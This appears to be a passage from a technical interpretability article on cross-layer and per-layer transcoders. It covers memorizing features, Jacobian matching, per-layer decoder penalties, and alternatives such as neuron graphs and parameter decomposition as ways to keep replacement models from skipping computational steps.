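$$m(f) = \text{ReLU}\big(y_f(p)\cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p)\cdot u_j\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is $p$ rescaled to length 1, and $u_j$ is the direction of the $j$-th number. A faithful feature that writes only the first number scores 0, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. The memorizing feature scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Olah calls the measure crude and presents the whole study as an informal note whose claims deserve low confidence.

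When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder had a memorizing feature alongside features for the first three numbers. Those three features had rotated slightly so that they were inactive on $p$. A transcoder can therefore use the right mechanism on most inputs and a different one on a frequent input. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses. Memorizing them has an added benefit in a CLT, because a feature that recognizes a passage can also write to later layers.

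Removing repeated passages from the transcoder's training data should weaken this incentive. But language models also memorize some of these passages, and a transcoder that wasn't trained on them would probably describe that memorization poorly.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two systems respond to small changes in input. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum over its active neurons, where each term combines a neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, doesn't change the Jacobian. Olah therefore treats the Jacobian, measured over many inputs, as a natural description of a single layer's mechanism.

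At $p$, the first three rows and columns of the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

if the memorizing feature has $w = 1$ and no other feature is active. Increasing the first input slightly changes only the first output in the model, but it changes all three outputs in the transcoder.

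Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the example it is 6, because the six off-diagonal entries each differ by 1. Changing the steepness $w$ can reduce it to 2 but no further, so a memorizing feature still incurs a penalty even if its response is less steep.

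Calculating the complete matrices would be very expensive in a language model. If each layer reads and writes vectors of 2,000 numbers, each Jacobian has four million entries, and training would need a new one for every token. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. On average, this gives the same loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v \big\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\big\|^2$$

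The constant $K$ depends on the distribution of $v$, and it is 1 if every entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Of the eight such vectors in the example, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) each give a squared difference of 12 and the other six each give 4, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6, as it should be. One random vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training examples.

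Adding this term removed the memorizing feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could also satisfy the term by manipulating its gradients, as models sometimes learn to do in research on adversarial attacks. Olah saw something similar. A feature with large weights and a very negative offset can have a steep slope while hardly being active. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) outputs only 0.01 at x = 1, so its L1 penalty is tiny, but its slope there is 100. A tanh penalty helps because it can be steep enough near zero to penalize such a feature almost as much as a fully active one. Olah also suggests penalizing each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is easy to approximate by multiplying the norms of its input and output weights.

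Even a faithful transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. Suppose a model spreads one feature over 10 neurons that also help represent other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature itself and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would describe nine responses that have little to do with the current input. He therefore recommends a closer match but not an exact one, though nobody knows how close it should be. Whatever the right level is, the similarity of about 0.3 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B leaves a lot of room for improvement.

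### Would this stop a CLT from skipping a layer?

Olah tested Jacobian matching on only one layer, so his experiment doesn't show whether the method would prevent a CLT from skipping a step. The Boolean network suggests it could, provided the loss compares how each layer responds to the stream it actually reads.

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a small increase in any of e, f, g or h raises the network's i by the same amount, so those four derivatives are 1, while the derivatives for a to d are 0. If the CLT has no active feature in layer 1, its prediction of i can't respond to anything that changes after layer 0, so all eight of its derivatives are 0. The squared differences between the two sets of derivatives sum to 4. For a PLT that used the shortcut features in layer 1, the sum would be 8, because those features respond to a to d and the real neuron doesn't, which adds another 4.

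Averaged over all 16 inputs, the mismatch for the CLT is 1 (taking the slope of a ReLU to be 0 at its corner). The CLT's lookup table leaves layer 1 empty, which lowers the sparsity penalty by slightly less than 0.2 per input compared with the PLTs' lookup table. A Jacobian term with one fifth of the sparsity weight would therefore be enough to make the real second step the better solution.

The derivatives of the final output with respect to the original inputs (the end-to-end Jacobian) can't alone distinguish the network from the hand-built shortcut. On the same input, raising a or c raises i at a rate of 1 in both, and raising b or d lowers it at the same rate, because both compute the same function in that region.

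Matching each layer separately also penalizes harmless merging. If two layers work in parallel on the same input, a CLT can represent both with one feature that reads at the first layer. The second layer's MLP responds to changes in the stream it reads, but the merged feature doesn't, so the loss would push the CLT to add another feature in the second layer. Applied strictly, this loss term would turn a CLT into something close to a set of PLTs.

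A possible compromise is to use only changes to what earlier layers wrote, instead of random vectors. When two layers compute in parallel, the second doesn't use the first's output, so neither the model nor the merged feature would respond to the change, and there would be no penalty. If the second layer turns Dallas into Texas, the model would respond, and the CLT would have to respond too. The loss would still penalize merging an amplified feature, because the second layer also depends on the first in that case. In effect, this would build a small handoff ablation into training. The approach is untested, as is any form of Jacobian matching for CLTs.

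### Charging for each write

Lange and colleagues think the most promising near-term experiment is to change the decoder penalty. They propose replacing the joint norm of a feature's decoders with a sum of separate norms, one for each layer, so that a feature writing to $N$ layers would be penalized as much as $N$ separate features. They had not trained a CLT this way when they proposed it.

The only reported trial of summed norms as a remedy comes from Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for the open Qwen 3 models. He saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers, but he describes the experiment as small and gives no figures. That distribution is also only an indirect measure of skipped steps, since features could move between layers for other reasons. The result makes sense if he left the sum inside a single tanh.

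Take the lookup feature that writes e and g in layer 0, with a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, and consider what it costs to write i in layer 1 as well. With summed norms inside one tanh, the added penalty is

$$\tanh(\sqrt{2} + 1) - \tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98 - 0.89 = 0.10$$

A separate layer-1 feature would incur a sparsity penalty of 0.76. The shortcut's penalty has doubled, but it is still much smaller than the real step's, because the tanh was already close to its maximum.

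| Penalty on decoder norms | Added cost of writing i from the active lookup feature | Cost of a separate layer-1 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Joint norm in one tanh (original) | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Summed norms in one tanh | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| A separate tanh for each layer | 0.76 | 0.76 |

To restore the full price, each layer's decoder norm needs a tanh of its own. The total for a feature would then be

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell'} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|\, a^{\ell}\big)$$

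Summing inside the tanh penalizes weak writes more heavily. For a write with strength 0.1, the penalty would be about 26 times the original, though still only 0.02. This could help remove the small random writes present at the start of training before any of them grow into a shortcut.

Hansen also found that summed norms gave the decoders a wider range of norms, which made it harder to choose the constant $c$ inside the tanh. For example, in a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B, a feature that writes with strength 1 to every layer has a joint norm of 6 but a summed norm of 36. A value of $c$ that keeps the tanh responsive for features writing to one layer would put this feature far into the flat part. Hansen suggests that also penalizing decoder norms directly might help. A separate tanh for each layer would avoid most of the problem, since the number of layers would no longer affect the input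 to any one tanh.

Even the full penalty would only remove the shortcut's advantage in the penalty term. On the Boolean network, the lookup table in a CLT would have the same penalty whether it wrote i from layer 0 or used a separate feature in layer 1, and the dictionary would still need one fewer feature if it skipped the real step. Merging repeated features is the main reason to train a CLT, and the change would remove most of the incentive to do so. The change also doesn't apply to TopK CLTs, which have no decoder penalty.

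### Limiting the span, evening out L0 and following the neurons

The other remedies that Lange and colleagues propose do not change the decoder penalty. One is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. This would also reduce the computation needed for training, because a model with 80 layers would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Lindsey and colleagues also list a restricted range among the open questions in their joint report, mainly to save computation.

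Limiting how many layers a feature can write to should help with long skips. Suppose the model writes Texas in layer 7 and Austin in layer 20. A feature that can write only to its own layer and the next four must read at layer 16 or later to contribute to layer 20. By then the feature could read Texas from the stream, but Dallas may still be there too, and the feature could read that instead. A limited range therefore still allows the shortcut, as PLTs do. In the Boolean network, the CLT skips only from one layer to the next, so even a two-layer range would allow the same shortcut. Lange and colleagues expect the limit to prevent the worst cases in practice, but not to guarantee faithfulness.

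They also suggest penalizing large differences in L0 between layers, but warn that this could force the CLT to invent features for a layer that does very little. For example, the Boolean network's true circuit averages one active neuron in layer 0 and 0.25 in layer 1, so the penalty would count against the correct circuit. A CLT could also satisfy the penalty by activating useless features in the empty layer. TopK with a fixed number of features per layer already guarantees an even L0, but it doesn't guarantee faithful circuits.

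Their remaining proposal is to reward features whose activity correlates with that of real neurons in the same layer. This would work well on the Boolean network. If every layer-0 feature had to copy one of the neurons e to h, the CLT couldn't predict i exactly without using layer 1, because i is active only when both XORs are true, which no weighted sum of e to h can reproduce. The best weighted sum, with a constant offset, would still explain two thirds of the variance in i, so under strong sparsity pressure the CLT might learn an approximate shortcut instead of an exact one.

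Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a related change to how PLTs are initialized. They started each feature's encoder at the direction that one of the MLP's neurons reads, with a little noise, and its decoder at zero, then trained as usual. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%. The corresponding share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer features that never activate.

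So features can follow neurons much more closely without a loss of accuracy, and the usual features depend partly on where training starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they don't know whether the new features describe the computation faithfully. They also did not try the method on a CLT, where a feature could start as a copy of a neuron and still write to later layers. A rule that tied every feature to one neuron would also miss the many concepts that a model spreads over several neurons.

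### Other transcoder designs

Researchers have changed transcoders and crosscoders in several ways for other reasons, mostly to reduce error or make training more efficient. They measured how well these designs reconstruct a model and, in some cases, how they affect attribution graphs, but did not check whether any of them recovers a skipped step.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| PLTs with a linear skip connection | Lower reconstruction error, but usually no better replacement score |
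| Incremental CLTs | Similar to PLTs with the same number of parameters, or to CLTs if they also have skip connections |
| CLTs with one decoder vector shared across layers | No better than incremental CLTs on error or replacement score |
| Crosscoders with shared structure and layer masking | 25–50% lower error, and features that depend on about twice as many layers |

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) defines a transcoder with a skip connection, the extra linear route mentioned earlier, as

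$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

and reports that it approximates an MLP better at no cost to interpretability scores. In a set of such PLTs, a feature's write can pass through the skip connections of later layers and so affect their outputs, somewhat as a CLT feature does. There is a useful difference, though. If someone deletes the feature's write from the stream, the later skip connection no longer receives it and the prediction changes, while a CLT's direct decoder would carry on as before. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the replacement scores didn't improve because skip connections also pass along errors from earlier layers.

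The incremental CLTs that Lindsey and colleagues tested let each feature read and write at every layer. A feature's activation at a given layer depends on the running total of what it has read so far, so it can respond to changes partway through the model. In the earlier example of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, an ordinary CLT feature reading at layer 1 can't respond to Denmark, but an incremental one could. It could also fail to respond, because the contributions from early layers stay in the total.

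Sharing one decoder vector across layers would interfere with shortcuts more directly. The lookup features in the Boolean network write e or f, and g or h, in layer 0, then i in layer 1. A feature with a shared decoder has to write in the same direction in every layer, so writing i would require another active feature, and skipping the step would no longer reduce L0. But real features often change direction as they move through a model. To make the design work reasonably well, Lindsey and colleagues had to let training adjust each feature's strength and offset in each layer. The design would be worth testing for skipped steps, even though its scores were unremarkable.

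Layer masking randomly hides a layer's activations from a crosscoder during training and still requires it to reconstruct them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) used it in *fmxcoders* because ordinary crosscoder features wrote to all eight layers studied but depended mainly on about two. Hiding each layer 5% of the time and forcing the weights for different layers to share structure roughly doubled the number of layers the features depended on. The resulting features more often represented concepts, such as US states, and less often surface patterns, such as digits.

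For a CLT, the same kind of masking could make shortcuts more likely. Suppose training hides B from the CLT but keeps the unaltered model's value of C as the target. Features that read B would fail, so the CLT would be rewarded for bypassing B and reading A. To encourage the real step from B to C, training would also have to remove B from the model, let the model recompute C, and use the new value as the target. The resulting data would separate A from B, which ordinary data never do.

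### Replacing the transcoder altogether

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues still replace each MLP, but with small matrices that each switch on for certain inputs and transform the residual stream. A transcoder feature can write in only one direction. At the same L0 and parameter count, the mixture had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders, and its Jacobian was substantially closer to the MLP's. Transcoders appeared to get less faithful by this second measure as they grew. The Jacobian comparison isn't entirely even, because the Jacobian of a transcoder with 50 active features can have at most 50 independent directions, while 50 matrices can supply many more.

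This is better evidence about mechanism than reconstruction alone, but it only covers how one layer responds at a time. A matrix can still read an early input from the residual stream instead of an intermediate feature. The method's graphs are also somewhat harder to interpret, because a matrix doesn't represent a single concept and many edges pass through matrices that activate on words such as "is".

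Using the model's own neurons as features avoids learned shortcuts completely. Neuron activations come from the model itself, so training can't introduce a lookup feature, and the neuron graph of the Boolean network is the true circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, tracing neurons found a group for the Texas step. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at practical levels of sparsity, neuron graphs for Gemma have lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders, because keeping only the most active neurons leaves more of each MLP's output unexplained.

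Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 matter, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. A reader might see every step in the neuron graph and still not recognize that one of them represents "red".

Parameter decomposition comes closest to training against shortcuts. It splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the original weights, and looks for a small set of parts that is enough on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 matter for each token.

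Requiring the parts to add up to the model's weights doesn't rule out a lookup table. The paper describes an extreme case in which each training input has its own part that produces the right output, and one leftover part makes the total equal the weights. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the model works. Training therefore also requires that any combination of the parts not needed on an input can be removed without changing the output. A lookup table fails this requirement because leaving on a few of the parts for other inputs would disrupt the output.

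The same rule would protect the second step of the Boolean network. Neuron i reads e to h with fixed weights, and removing those weights on a true input turns i off, so the decomposition has to count them as needed. The decomposition could add one part that computes something from a to d and another that cancels it, but removing only one of the two would change the result. The rule therefore tests each candidate decomposition with ablations during training, which a CLT's loss never does.

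Training can't check every combination of parts to remove, so it uses random combinations and ones that an optimizer chooses to do the most damage. In the language model's decomposition, longer searches found more harmful combinations, even though they removed only parts that were supposed to be unnecessary. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Keeping only the needed parts also hurts performance, and the model then predicts text about as well as it did after roughly a tenth of its original training.

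PLTs and CLTs trained in the usual way did worse than the decomposition for the same number of active parts. The decomposition lost that advantage when all the methods had comparable training objectives, but it performed better when tested on an objective other than its own. Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models. The language model case studies trace how the model chooses pronouns and closes brackets. Nobody knew the complete circuits for these tasks in advance, so the case studies can't establish that no step is missing.

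The paper argues that requiring complete robustness may be too strict, since an optimizer can exploit faint, random interference between parts that hardly matter. It suggests requiring robustness only to ablations that researchers would realistically perform. If the concern is skipped steps, those ablations should include blocking what one layer passes to the next.
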